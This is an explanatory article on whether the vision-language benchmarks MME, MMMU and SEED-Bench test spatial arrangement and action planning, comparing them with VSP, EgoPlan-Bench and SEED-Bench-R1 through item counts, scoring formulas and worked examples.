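# Do MME, MMMU and SEED-Bench measure spatial arrangement and action planning?

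## The claim and what would count as measuring these abilities

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most have three parts: an image encoder, a large language model, and an interface that connects the two (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *SpatialBench*). Many papers call these models "multimodal large language models". A user can give such a model a photograph and ask what is in it, or a chart and ask which bar is tallest. Researchers also hope to use these models to drive cars and guide robot hands.

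Researchers use benchmarks to compare vision-language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each with an image, a question and a correct answer, plus a rule for scoring a model's answers. Some benchmarks focus on one skill, such as reading text in images. A broad benchmark is meant to cover many abilities, and readers often see its result as a single number.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) consists of yes-or-no questions about images, sorted into 14 subtasks. Ten concern perception, such as whether an object is present and where it is, and four concern "cognition", such as calculation and translation. *SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains about 19,000 multiple-choice questions on images and videos. They fall under 12 headings, one of which is "spatial relation", and the overall score is an average across the headings. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains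 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. The images are often diagrams, charts or tables, and the questions usually require knowledge of the subject as well as a reading of the picture.

Developers often report all three together. *Differences That Matter* (2025), a paper on finding and repairing weaknesses in models, checks general ability on eight "widely used" benchmarks, including these three.

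### The charge in VSP

In *VSP* (July 2024), Wu, Zhao and colleagues introduced a test of visual spatial planning, which they define as understanding how the objects in a scene are arranged and designing actions that bring about a desired outcome. They wrote that existing benchmarks mostly test whether a model understands the content of an image and can reason about it, and "often overlook the ability to comprehend the spatial arrangements of entities within images", as well as the ability to devise plans that respect the practical restrictions of a scene.

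The VSP paper supported this claim with one small table that gave a short description and a few keywords for each of five benchmarks. These were MME, MMMU, SEED-Bench, MM-Vet (problems that need several abilities together) and MathVision (math problems with pictures). Only SEED-Bench and MM-Vet had the keyword "spatial relation". "Spatial planning" appeared only in VSP's own row.

So even by its own criteria, the table did not support the complaint that SEED-Bench fails to measure spatial arrangement. In their review of earlier work, Wu and colleagues conceded that some benchmarks cover spatial relations but wrote that these often leave out complex planning.

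In the later version of *VSP*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) dropped the keywords from the table and marked each ability as covered or not covered.

| Benchmark | Keywords, July 2024 | Spatial relations, 2025 | Planning, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | perception, reasoning | covered | not covered |
| SEED-Bench | perception, reasoning, spatial relation | covered | not covered |
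| MM-Vet | perception, reasoning, spatial relation | covered | not covered |
| MMMU | multi-discipline knowledge, reasoning | not covered | not covered |
| MathVision | mathematical reasoning | not covered | not covered |

The new mark for MME looks like a correction, since position was among its subtasks from the start. The wording also became milder. In 2025 the complaint was mainly that few benchmarks investigate why models fail at spatial planning, and the revised table lists two other tests, AlgoPuzzle and MMSI, as covering planning. The claim common to both versions is that none of the three broad benchmarks tests planning and that MMMU does not test spatial relations either, which is narrower than the sentence people are likely to quote.

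Both tables record judgments about what a benchmark is for, and neither gives item counts. "Spatial relation" is also a coarse label, because a benchmark could have hundreds of questions about whether a cup is left of a plate and never require a model to understand the layout of a whole room. Checking the claim requires more detail than the tables give.

### Four levels, shown on one maze

Most of the criteria for measuring these abilities come from VSP's design. Its two original scenarios are mazes and stacks of colored blocks, and each has a main planning task plus four smaller tasks that test the skills it requires. One of the smaller tasks is about a single object (is there a hole in this square?) and involves no relation between things. The other three and the main task form four ascending levels: pairwise relation, whole arrangement, action consequence and constrained plan.

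The worked example in Wu and colleagues' prompts is a maze with four rows and four columns. The player starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the bottom right. There are two holes, one directly to the right of the starting square and one in the bottom left corner. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Stepping into a hole loses the game, and walking into the edge of the map has no effect.

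A pairwise relation is the position of one object relative to another. Here, the player is above and to the left of the goal. This can be determined from two of the sixteen squares, and moving both holes would not change the answer.

The whole arrangement is the positions of the player, the goal and both holes. In VSP the model has to pick the one correct description of the maze out of four. Suppose a wrong description places the player and the goal correctly but puts the first hole below the player instead of to the right. Only a model that has also located the holes can reject it. VSP's items are somewhat easier than this example suggests, because two of the four descriptions give the wrong grid size and a model can rule those out by counting rows.

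Action consequence is the state of the scene after a given series of actions. For example, the moves up, down, right, down, right leave the player at row 3, column 3, safe but two squares short of the goal. The first move does nothing because the player is already at the top edge. In VSP's maze version of this task, a model only has to answer yes or no to whether the sequence is safe. About half of the sequences are safe, so a model can get about half of these items right by guessing.

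For a constrained plan, the model has to produce the moves itself. One plan that works is down, right, right, down, down, right. Any successful plan needs at least six moves, and a six-move plan must have exactly three downs and three rights. There are 20 ways to order those. Ten start with a move right and end in the first hole, and one starts with three moves down and ends in the second, which leaves nine that work. There are 4,096 possible six-move sequences, so a random one succeeds about once in 450 tries. Because several plans can be correct, Wu and colleagues check each answer with a script instead of comparing it with a single stored solution.

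The difference between producing a plan and choosing one matters for broad benchmarks. If an item offers four routes, a model can trace each one and see which arrives, so the item tests action consequence four times. On this strict definition, MME's yes-or-no format and SEED-Bench's four-option format cannot test for a constrained plan, whatever the questions are about. One could object that the definition excludes too much, since a model might work out its own route and then look for the match. That seems fair, but a correct answer would not show which method the model had used.

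Other researchers have proposed similar hierarchies. Xu and colleagues use five levels, with relations second, the consequences of actions fourth and planning fifth. *SpatialTree* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses four, running from perception through "mental mapping" and "mental simulation" to acting in an environment. It puts causal reasoning and planning side by side within one level, so the order of VSP's top two levels is less settled than its layout suggests. Both groups also include video, where a model has to piece a place together from partial views. VSP's mazes are flat and fully visible, so success on them would be weak evidence that a model could find its way through a real building.

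### What validity means for a benchmark

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what its designers intend, a question they call construct validity. Researchers who study AI benchmarks have borrowed several parts of this concept.

Content validity is how well a test's items cover all the important parts of the ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the failure as covering "only an easily measurable subset". In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool to find such gaps. When they changed a query from Python to Go, the number of matching items across more than 20 benchmark suites fell sharply, so a high score for "programming" may mostly measure Python. Similarly, a benchmark whose only spatial items are pairwise relations would have low content validity for the four levels together.

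Convergent validity is whether a test's scores agree with scores from other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity is whether they differ from scores on tests of other abilities. If MME's position score measured general spatial ability, models that rank high on it should also rank high on mazes, and its rankings should match maze rankings more closely than they match translation rankings.

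The usual way to check what a test measures is to compare it with one that researchers have already validated, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated this way. They instead ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests with the same label ranked the models alike. Tests of "reasoning" and tests of "knowledge" agreed across the two labels about as well as within them. One test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

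They also found that, across their reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A low correlation between a yes-or-no benchmark and a maze test therefore doesn't prove that they measure different abilities. This concern is perhaps mild here, because the clearest split in their data was between tests graded by another language model and all other tests, and neither MME nor VSP's main task is graded that way.

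For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about four benchmarks in ten with a definition that most people in the field would accept. Evidence of validity came with 53.4% of the benchmarks, and a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities came with 35.2%. The reviewers' judgments were somewhat noisy. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate, with a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

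*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses the same figures to conclude that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless", which goes further than the review does. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K, a set of math problems, generally valid for grade-school math, but advise care when people use its scores to make claims about logical reasoning. The concern with MME, SEED-Bench and MMMU is also that people will use their scores to make claims that go beyond what the benchmarks test.

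### Containing an item and revealing a weakness

The VSP tables address whether a broad benchmark contains items of a certain kind. Whether its headline score would reveal a weakness of that kind is a separate question, and it matters to people who choose a model by that score.

A benchmark can contain the items and still hide the weakness. Let *w* be the share of planning items in a benchmark, *p* a model's accuracy on them and *r* its accuracy on the rest. The headline score is then

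*S* = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

With *w* at 5% and *r* at 90%, a model that plans as well as it does everything else scores 90%, while a model that fails every planning item scores 85.5%. A model that plans adequately but is slightly worse at everything can also score 85.5%, so the total score can't distinguish it from the model that fails every planning item.

The MME leaderboards contain a real case, in a later version of the paper that covers 30 models. Adding the perception and cognition scores that Fu and colleagues published gives 1,926.57 for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 1,915.13 for InfMLLM, which is nearly a tie. On the position subtask, GPT-4V scored 95 and InfMLLM 143.33. This gap is visible in the subtask scores but not in the total.

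Scores on a benchmark with no planning items might still predict planning scores, if the models that do well on it also tend to plan well. Desai and colleagues note that a single dimension of general ability may account for performance across many benchmarks, and that their analysis does not separate it out. If newer models are better at nearly everything, almost any two tests will rank a mixed group of old and new models in a similar order.

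A forecast of that kind describes the usual relation between two scores, so it is least reliable for a model that departs from the trend. But a buyer or safety evaluator would especially want to catch a model with strong general scores and an unusual weakness in planning. The forecast could miss that model even if the two scores correlate highly across fifty models.

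## Spatial and action questions in MME and SEED-Bench

MME tests spatial arrangement with 60 yes-or-no questions about position. SEED-Bench has 657 multiple-choice questions about the relative positions of two objects and 978 about where a single object is. Almost all of these questions test only pairwise relations. SEED-Bench also has more than 2,000 questions about what people in videos do next or have just done. These seem closer to planning, but a model can answer them without a plan or get them wrong despite having a good one.

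### MME's position questions

Fu and colleagues collected 1,187 images and wrote two questions about each, which makes 2,374 questions. The 14 subtasks differ a lot in size.

| Subtasks | Group | Images in each | Questions in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, count, position, color | perception | 30 | 60 |
| Movie posters | perception | 147 | 294 |
| Celebrities | perception | 170 | 340 |
| Scenes, landmarks, artworks | perception | 200 | 400 |
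| Reading text | perception | 20 | 40 |
| Commonsense reasoning | cognition | 70 | 140 |
| Calculation, translation, code reasoning | cognition | 20 | 40 |

More than three quarters of the questions in MME are about recognizing a poster, celebrity, scene, landmark or artwork, and 2.5% are about position.

The position images come from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Fu and colleagues wrote new questions for them, so that a model that had seen the photographs in training would not also have seen the answers. Each image has two questions, and the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. For a photograph of a motorcycle next to a bus, for example, the questions could be whether the motorcycle is to the right of the bus and whether it is to the left. This is the lowest level on the scale from pairwise relation to constrained plan, since a model can ignore everything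 in the scene except those two objects.

None of the other 13 subtasks gets any higher. Two of the cognition subtasks touch on action. In commonsense reasoning, a model might have to judge whether a down jacket in an image is suitable for cold weather. In code reasoning, it has to read a short program in an image and work out what the program does. That is a kind of action consequence, but the steps change the state of a program rather than a scene.

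### How MME's scoring weights position

Fu and colleagues compute two percentages for each subtask and add them:

*subtask score* = 100 × (correct questions ÷ all questions) + 100 × (images with both questions correct ÷ all images)

MME calls the second percentage "accuracy+". The maximum score is 200 points per subtask, which makes 2,000 for perception, 800 for cognition and 2,800 in all. Random guessing would score about 50 points on the first percentage and 25 on the second, or 75 per subtask and 1,050 over the whole benchmark. A model that always answers yes gets 50 per subtask, because it never gets both questions about an image right.

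Every subtask has the same maximum score, so questions in small subtasks carry more weight. Position has 2.5% of the questions but 7.1% of the points, and one position question carries as much weight as nearly seven landmark questions. Even so, a model that drops from a perfect position score to random guessing loses only 125 points, or 4.5% of the maximum total score.

GPT-4V scored 95 points on position, which tests left and right. This score is the sum of 65.00% accuracy and 30.00% accuracy+. It is 20 points above what guessing would earn, but eight models scored higher, which put GPT-4V in the middle of the ranking. GPT-4V ranked first on cognition, which tests reasoning, with 517.14 of 800 points, and the runner-up had 445.71.

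GPT-4V scored zero on MME's celebrity questions because it refuses to identify people, and it lost more points there than it did through its poor grasp of position. The total score alone doesn't show whether a model lost points because it refused to answer or because it misread the image.

Fu and colleagues reported that position was the weakest of the four basic recognition subtasks and wrote that current models were not sensitive enough to position. Fourteen of the 30 models scored below the 75 points expected from guessing. The subtask results already showed in 2023 that vision-language models had trouble with spatial relations.

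### How much sixty questions can show

A subtask this small gives a noisy estimate. If a model answers 65% of 60 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 60), or about 6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 77%. The combined score is noisier because getting both questions right on an image raises both percentages at once. For GPT-4V's score of 95, calculating image by image gives a standard error of about 12.5 points and an interval from about 70 to 120, which includes the 75 points expected from guessing.

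GPT-4V was probably not guessing, though. It got 39 of 60 questions right, including both questions on 9 of the 30 images. It got at most one right on each of the other 21 images, so its remaining 21 correct answers must be one per image. Presumably it gave the same answer to both questions on those images, for example by agreeing that the motorcycle was on the left and also that it was on the right. If so, it was correct all nine times it gave two different answers, which random guessing would achieve only once in 512 tries. Apparently GPT-4V could read the relation in some photographs but had no consistent answer for most.

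The larger gaps between models are real despite the noise. Lion and SPHINX tied for the highest score, 153.33, about three standard errors above GPT-4V's. The seven highest scores range from 126.67 to 153.33, and 30 images are too few to rank those seven models reliably.

The prompt also affects the score. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffolding Coordinates to Promote Vision-Language Coordination in Large Multi-Modal Models*, ran GPT-4V on the 60 position questions and got 51.7% with a plain prompt, one question better than chance. Asking the model to think step by step did not change the score. When they laid a six-by-six grid of dots over each photograph, labeled the dots with coordinates, and told the model to use them, accuracy rose to 75.0%. GPT-4V thus got 31, 39 or 45 questions right depending on who tested it and how, although OpenAI may have changed the model between the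 MME run and this test.

The grid adds no facts about the motorcycle or the bus, so its effect suggests that the model failed partly in turning visual information into a statement about position. It also suggests that accuracy on plain questions understates what the model can do with help. A ten-point accuracy gap between two models on MME position may come from the prompt or from chance.

### How Li and colleagues built SEED-Bench

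Li and colleagues use still images for nine of their 12 dimensions and video for the other three. One image dimension covers the scene as a whole. Five cover particular objects or people, which Li and colleagues call "instances": what they are, their attributes, where they are, how many there are and how they interact. The remaining image dimensions cover spatial relations, visual reasoning and text in the image. The video dimensions are action recognition, action prediction and procedure understanding.

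SEED-Bench calls its group of image questions "spatial understanding", and its results table has a column headed "Spatial". The column is easy to misread because it covers questions such as what the weather is like and what a table is made of. The best model in 2023, a version of InstructBLIP, scored 58.76% in that column, while the best accuracy on the spatial relation dimension was 40%.

Language models wrote SEED-Bench's image questions without seeing the images. Li and colleagues started from a large collection of captioned web pictures and kept those with enough objects. Several vision models then turned each picture into text by writing captions, drawing a box around each object, listing colors and materials, and reading any writing. ChatGPT received this text, with each box given as four numbers between 0 and 1, and wrote questions with one correct option and three wrong ones. GPT-4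 did the same for visual reasoning.

Li and colleagues' instructions to ChatGPT limited what SEED-Bench could contain. For spatial relation, ChatGPT had to write questions about "two objects", mainly from their coordinates. For instance location, a model should be able to answer "without having to look at other objects". For scene understanding, the questions had to be about the overall theme of the picture, not individual objects. A question about how five or six things are arranged in a room fits none of these instructions. SEED-Bench therefore lacks questions about whole arrangements because of its design, and more questions from the same process would not have fixed this.

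A second limit is that the boxes are flat, so they show that a tree is left of a house but not which of the two is nearer to the camera. One published example still includes "in front of the house" and "behind the house" among its options. ChatGPT would have had to get the depth from a caption or infer it.

The first check removed questions that three language models could all answer without the image. In the second, human annotators looked at each image, chose the correct option, assigned the question to a dimension, and removed questions with no correct option or more than one. This second check should have caught most depth errors, and it makes the answers fairly trustworthy, but it could not add types of questions that ChatGPT had not written.

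### SEED-Bench's headline average

Li and colleagues describe the overall score as an average across the 12 dimensions, but elsewhere in the paper they define accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly. The two measures differ because the dimensions range from 85 to 4,649 questions.

The published scores show that SEED-Bench's overall score is an average over questions, so a dimension's weight depends on how many of its questions passed the checks. The image group has 14,233 of the 19,242 questions, or 74%. BLIP-2 scored 49.74 on the image group, 36.71 on the video group and 46.35 overall, which implies a weight of 0.74 for the image group. The other 17 models' scores imply the same weight, up to rounding. If all 12 dimensions counted equally, the image group's weight would be 9/12, or 0.75, and BLIP-2's overall score would be 46.48.

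That weight is small for spatial questions. Spatial relation has 657 questions, or 3.4% of the 2023 total, and instance location has 978, or 5.1%. Instance attribute, which covers color, shape and material, has 4,649 and makes up almost a quarter of the score. These counts come from a 2024 version of the benchmark, in which Li and colleagues kept the original twelve dimensions and expanded the total to 27. (The 2023 paper assigns the 4,649 questions to location, apparently by mistake, since the later chart assigns them to attribute.) A model that guesses on every spatial relation question will score only about 2.6 points lower than an otherwise identical model that gets them all right.

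The dimension scores are more useful. SEED-Bench has 657 spatial relation questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so its spatial relation score is much less noisy than MME's position score. The table lists the four relevant dimensions and the best accuracy on each in the 2024 results. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Dimension | Questions | Sample question | Best accuracy | Level |
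|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance location | 978 | Where is the dog located in the living room? | 60.5% | single object or pairwise relation |
| Spatial relation | 657 | Where is the tree in relation to the house? | 53.4% | pairwise relation |
| Action prediction | 1,225 | What action do you anticipate following the end of this video? | 40.5% | none of the four |
| Procedure understanding | 1,023 | Can you recognize the actions in this video and list them in order? | 33.5% | none of the four |

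The dog question is supposed to be about one object, but its options are the fireplace, the table, the chair and the rug, so a model has to relate the dog to a piece of furniture to answer it. Some of the location questions therefore test pairwise relations in practice, and such questions make up between 3.4% and 8.5% of SEED-Bench.

InternLM-XComposer-VL had the best score on both spatial dimensions. It reached 74.8% on scene understanding and 76.3% on instance interaction, more than 20 points above its 53.4% on spatial relation. Models released since then are far stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap does show that the dimension scores could expose a spatial weakness, and Li and colleagues listed weaker understanding of spatial relationships among their findings in 2023. VSP's statement that benchmarks "often overlook" spatial arrangement is hard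 to defend for SEED-Bench if "arrangement" means any spatial content, but defensible if it means the positions of everything relevant in a scene.

### Predicting an action and planning one

The three video dimensions made up 26% of the 2023 headline score. If each of the 1,740 action recognition clips had one question, action prediction and procedure understanding together made up about 17%, five times the weight of spatial relation. Whether these two dimensions measure planning therefore matters for interpreting the score.

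Action recognition is the easiest to rule out as a test of action planning. A typical question has options such as throwing something in the air and catching it, or throwing it and letting it fall. The clip shows the outcome, so a model doesn't have to work out what an action would lead to.

In procedure understanding, the model watches a video of someone preparing breakfast and picks the list of actions that matches what the person did. This requires attention over a long clip and some sense of order, but the model doesn't have to consider any action the person did not take. The published example can be answered without a sense of order, because its four options list largely different actions. Only one mentions opening a milk cap, so a model can answer correctly by noticing the cap.

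It is hard to say whether action prediction tests planning. The model sees a clip of someone in a kitchen and must choose what happens next, for instance whether the person will stir, wash, add or slice the potatoes. The question involves the future and a sequence of purposeful actions, but it includes no stated goal or constraint. The correct answer is whatever the person in the video did, which Li and colleagues took from the video collection's existing labels.

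In the VSP maze, suppose the player's first move was down. Of the nine shortest safe routes from there to the goal, six go right next and three go down again. Either move is correct in a planning test, but in a prediction test only the move this player made is correct, even if it was a mistake. If the player went right, a model that answered "down" is marked wrong even though its route works.

Kitchen videos have the same problem. A cook might wash the potatoes or chop an onion first, and either order would work. They might also put down the knife to answer the phone. The annotators removed questions with more than one correct option, which probably eliminated the worst cases. The remaining answers still record what people did, with no check on whether an action would have worked.

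However, the easiest way to predict what people in a kitchen will do next is to work out their goal. A model that sees washed, whole potatoes next to a knife and a pan of hot water can infer that the person is making boiled potatoes, that the pieces have to be small, and that slicing comes next. To do this, it has to recognize the goal, know which steps depend on which others, and keep track of what has been done. Planning requires the same abilities, so a model that lacked them would be bad at both tasks.

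The reply seems right about what a skilled predictor would do, and it gives a reason to expect convergent validity between action prediction and tests that require a plan. But it doesn't show that the prediction questions test planning. A model could learn from many videos that washing usually comes before slicing, and predict well without knowing why. The questions in this dimension also can't reveal whether a model would propose an action the scene makes impossible, because the model never has to propose anything.

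Li and colleagues told GPT-4 that questions in the visual reasoning dimension could "provide guides and help to user's request", so some of them may be about what a person should do. That is closer to planning than anything in the video group. The dimension has 331 questions in the 2024 count, under 2% of the 2023 total, and its published example is about inferring that people have car trouble, not fixing the car.

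Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) draw the same boundary in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of how tests of these models have changed. They put SEED-Bench and MMMU on the third of four levels and long-horizon planning on the fourth. Like the table in VSP, their ranking is a judgment rather than a count of questions.

### EgoPlan-Bench: adding a goal

Five of SEED-Bench's six authors later helped build *EgoPlan-Bench* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023), a test specifically for planning. In that paper, they wrote that action anticipation resembles planning but "does not account for specific goals".

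Their questions do state a goal. In one, the model is given a video filmed from a cook's point of view and has to choose which action the cook should take next to mix the meat with yogurt. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 use each video's action labels to break the activity into goals and subgoals, then kept the goals that took between 4 and 20 actions. The wrong options are other actions from the same goal, so all four options sound sensible to someone who can't see how far the cook has got. The clip stops half a second before the next action, so that a hand on the tap doesn't give the answer away.

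The correct answer is still what the person in the video did. But two annotators also answered each question independently. They were told to choose the action that advances the goal and is possible with the objects in view, and if several actions qualified, to choose the one that should come first. Chen and colleagues kept a question only if both annotators agreed with each other and with the video. This removes cases where what the person did differs from what would have been sensible, which answers most of the objection to action prediction. The result was 4,939 questions.

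Chen and colleagues tested 28 models. GPT-4V scored highest on the validation set, at 37.98%, and most models scored 27% or 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They found that models tended to choose the option whose wording was closest to the goal. The top three models did clearly better on questions where the correct answer resembled the goal in meaning. In one failure, a model planned to pour olive oil on a salad that already had it.

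EgoPlan-Bench comes much closer to testing planning than SEED-Bench does, but it isn't strictly a test of constrained planning. The model chooses the next step from four options instead of producing a sequence, and it can choose correctly without knowing the step after that. In VSP's maze, by comparison, one wrong move out of six makes the plan fail.

### SEED-Bench-R1

A later benchmark, SEED-Bench-R1, shares the SEED-Bench name and includes planning questions. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to compare ways of training vision-language models after their main training. It has 50,269 training questions and three validation sets. As in EgoPlan-Bench, each question gives a video, a goal and four candidate next actions.

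The first two validation sets have 2,432 and 923 questions. Together they match EgoPlan-Bench's validation set in size and in the split between kitchens that appear in the training videos and kitchens that do not. The third set has 1,321 questions from *EgoPlan-Bench2* (2024), a successor that covers 24 scenarios across daily life, work, hobbies and recreation. SEED-Bench-R1 therefore takes its questions from outside SEED-Bench, despite the shared name. Developers usually report scores on the original SEED-Bench, which includes none of these questions.

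Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, in three ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers. Another was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The third was their own variant, which also rewards written reasoning that supports the answer.

| Training | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens | New tasks and places |
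|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 40.1% | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.2% | 46.3% | 42.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with consistency reward | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% |

The gains carried over to new settings, including golf and other activities outside the kitchen, so the model had learned more than the habits of particular cooks. It is less clear that it had learned to plan. Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly improved the model's perception, not its reasoning. After that training, the model's written reasoning was consistent with its final answer in only 57.9% of cases. In one example, the model reasoned that the next step was to move a golf ball onto the tee, then answered that it was to hit the ball with the club.

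## What MMMU's exam questions require

MMMU has no category for position or planning. Yue and colleagues sorted its questions by academic subject and type of image, so any spatial demands appear in questions about lenses, hearts and maps. Wu and colleagues judged that MMMU tests neither planning nor spatial relations. The questions printed in the MMMU paper support their judgment on planning. Their judgment on spatial relations was too strict, because a model can't answer some of these questions without working out where things are in a picture.

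### How the questions were chosen

MMMU's stated aim is to test perception (getting information out of the image), subject knowledge and reasoning. About 50 college students gathered questions from textbooks, online sources and lecture materials, and wrote some themselves. The questions cover 30 subjects in which pictures commonly carry useful information. Law and linguistics were left out because suitable questions were too hard to find. Yue and colleagues then cut the initial 13,000 questions to 11,550 by removing duplicates and very easy ones.

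Of MMMU's 11,550 questions, 10,861 (94%) are multiple choice and 689 need a short written answer. The main test has 10,500 questions, the validation set has 900 (30 from each subject), and the remaining 150 are worked examples for prompts. When a model gives no usable answer to a multiple-choice question, the scoring program picks an option at random, so refusing to answer lowers a model's score less than it does on MME.

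MMMU's images fall into 30 types. Nearly a third of the test questions have a diagram and more than a fifth have a table. In a table, position matters only for matching a row to a column. The subfields sound more spatial and include engineering graphics, surveying and mapping, structural engineering, geometry and anatomy.

The name of a subfield is a poor guide to what a question requires, though. In one surveying question, an airplane takes two overlapping photographs of flat ground, and the student has to find their scale and the distance between the two camera positions. The text gives the focal length, the flying height, the height of the ground, the overlap and the size of the prints. The scale is the focal length divided by the airplane's height above the ground, 200 mm to 1,250 m, or 1 cm to 62.5 m. All four options give the same distance, so the student can choose the answer from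 the scale alone, without the picture.

### Four questions, with and without the picture

The appendix of the MMMU paper prints more than 80 questions with GPT-4V's answers. In one calculus question, the student has to find the dimensions of a cone-shaped cup that holds 36π cubic inches of water and uses the least material. The volume fixes *r*²*h* at 108, where *r* is the radius and *h* the height, and the area to minimize is π*r*√(*r*² + *h*²). The minimum is at *r* = 3√2 and *h* = 6, and a student can find it without seeing the cup. GPT-4V got the question wrong because of an algebra error.

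A physiology question does need its picture, a front view of a heart with the four chambers labeled P, Q, R and S. The student has to choose the order in which returning blood passes through them. GPT-4V correctly recalled the order as right atrium, right ventricle, left atrium, left ventricle, but it chose S-R-P-Q instead of the correct answer, P-R-Q-S. Knowing physiology isn't enough to answer, because the illustrator could have assigned the letters in any order.

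A model can answer this question without working out the whole arrangement of the four chambers. Each of the four options starts with a different letter, so finding the right atrium is enough to choose correctly.

In an optics question, a narrow beam of light enters a lens, and the student has to pick which of five arrows shows its direction afterward. A converging lens bends a beam parallel to its axis through the focal point. GPT-4V stated this rule but chose arrow C instead of the correct answer, E. The annotators attributed the error to a poor sense of direction in the image. The student has to apply physics to predict the path, but the only spatial judgment is which arrow passes through the focal point.

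The most demanding spatial question in the appendix is about a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A map on the torus has eight regions, labeled A through H, and the student has to judge whether three colors are enough to give touching regions different colors. The answer depends on which regions touch, which is nearly the whole arrangement of the map. GPT-4V listed each region's neighbors but missed that D touches A as well as B and C, and it wrongly concluded that three colors were enough. But the only options are yes and no, so a model that can't read the map would be right half the time by guessing.

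A correct answer doesn't guarantee that a model has read the spatial arrangement, either. One engineering question shows a truss, a frame of connected bars, and asks how far one joint moves sideways under a load. GPT-4V chose the correct answer, 5.657 mm, but only because it made an error in its working, writing 8 mm for a division that should have given 4 mm. The paper lists the question among GPT-4V's successes.

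### Whether any question requires a plan

None of the printed questions asks for a constrained plan. The closest one shows the sequence of reactions that produces the drug raltegravir and asks which part of the molecule chemists could vary most efficiently to make related compounds. The answer is the ring that chemists attach in the last step, because they can make a large batch of the compound that comes just before that step, then finish each variant with one reaction. Anyone who answers by reasoning has to compare how much work each change would cause, which is part of planning, but the question supplies the sequence and offers four options.

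In another question, the student has to choose the order in which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths through a network, finishes with each point. This is a kind of action consequence, because the student follows a fixed procedure and reports what happens. The student needs to know which points are connected and how long each connection is, but the points could be moved around the page without changing the answer.

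The printed questions are less than 1% of MMMU, and Yue and colleagues chose them to illustrate successes and errors. The full benchmark also has questions from operations research and project management, which may well involve schedules or delivery routes. MMMU probably scores such material the way it scores the torus question. That question first tells the student to produce a coloring with four colors, which is a construction task with rules, but MMMU scores only the yes-or-no question that follows.

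The collection rules make this outcome likely. The answer to each question had to be one of the listed options or a short response, and the scoring program compares a model's answer with a stored one. That method can't score a task like the VSP maze, where several routes are correct. A question writer could ask for the length of the shortest route instead, and a model would probably have to plan to find it. A correct number would be indirect evidence of planning, but it wouldn't show whether the model's route avoided the holes.

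### GPT-4V's errors in 2023

GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test set in 2023, while the best open models scored about 34%. Yue and colleagues drew 150 of GPT-4V's errors at random and had expert annotators find the cause of each. The annotators attributed 35% to perception, 29% to lack of knowledge and 26% to reasoning. Most of the others came from misread text, refusals to answer or mistakes in the answer key.

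The MMMU paper's main example of a basic perceptual error is a management question about a small child on a plane whose oxygen masks have dropped. The student has to pick the picture that reconciles self-interest with care for others. The pictures have no printed numbers, so the student has to number them using a simple spatial rule given in the text, "from left to right, top to bottom". According to the annotators, GPT-4V recalled the right concept and reasoned correctly, but matched the numbers to the wrong pictures and answered 3 instead of 2.

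"Perceptual" covers much more than space, however. In one accounting question, GPT-4V read retained earnings as $6,000 when the table listed $4,200. In a history question, it misjudged the attitude of a political cartoon. The appendix prints 26 errors that the annotators classed at least partly as perceptual. By a rough count, about a dozen depend on where something is, such as which bone an arrow points to or where two curves cross. If the same share held for the perceptual errors among all 150, about one in six of the 150 would be spatial. That estimate is loose because the printed errors are a selection.

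Yue and colleagues also broke the scores down by image type. The table shows eight of the 30 types, with GPT-4V's accuracy and the best result among five open models. An image can belong to more than one type.

| Image type | Test questions | GPT-4V, 2023 | Best of five open models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 3,184 | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Tables | 2,267 | 61.8% | 29.8% |
| Plots and charts | 840 | 55.6% | 36.2% |
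| Photographs | 770 | 64.2% | 44.4% |
| Paintings | 453 | 75.9% | 57.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 336 | 40.2% | 28.3% |
| Maps | 170 | 61.8% | 47.6% |
| Technical blueprints | 162 | 38.9% | 28.4% |
| All | 10,500 | 55.7% | 34.0% |

GPT-4V scored lowest on geometric shapes, where layout seems to matter most. Its 40.2% there is about 15 points below its average, a gap unlikely to be due to chance because the standard error on 336 questions is under 3 points. The open models scored close to 23.9% there, which is the random-guessing score for the whole test.

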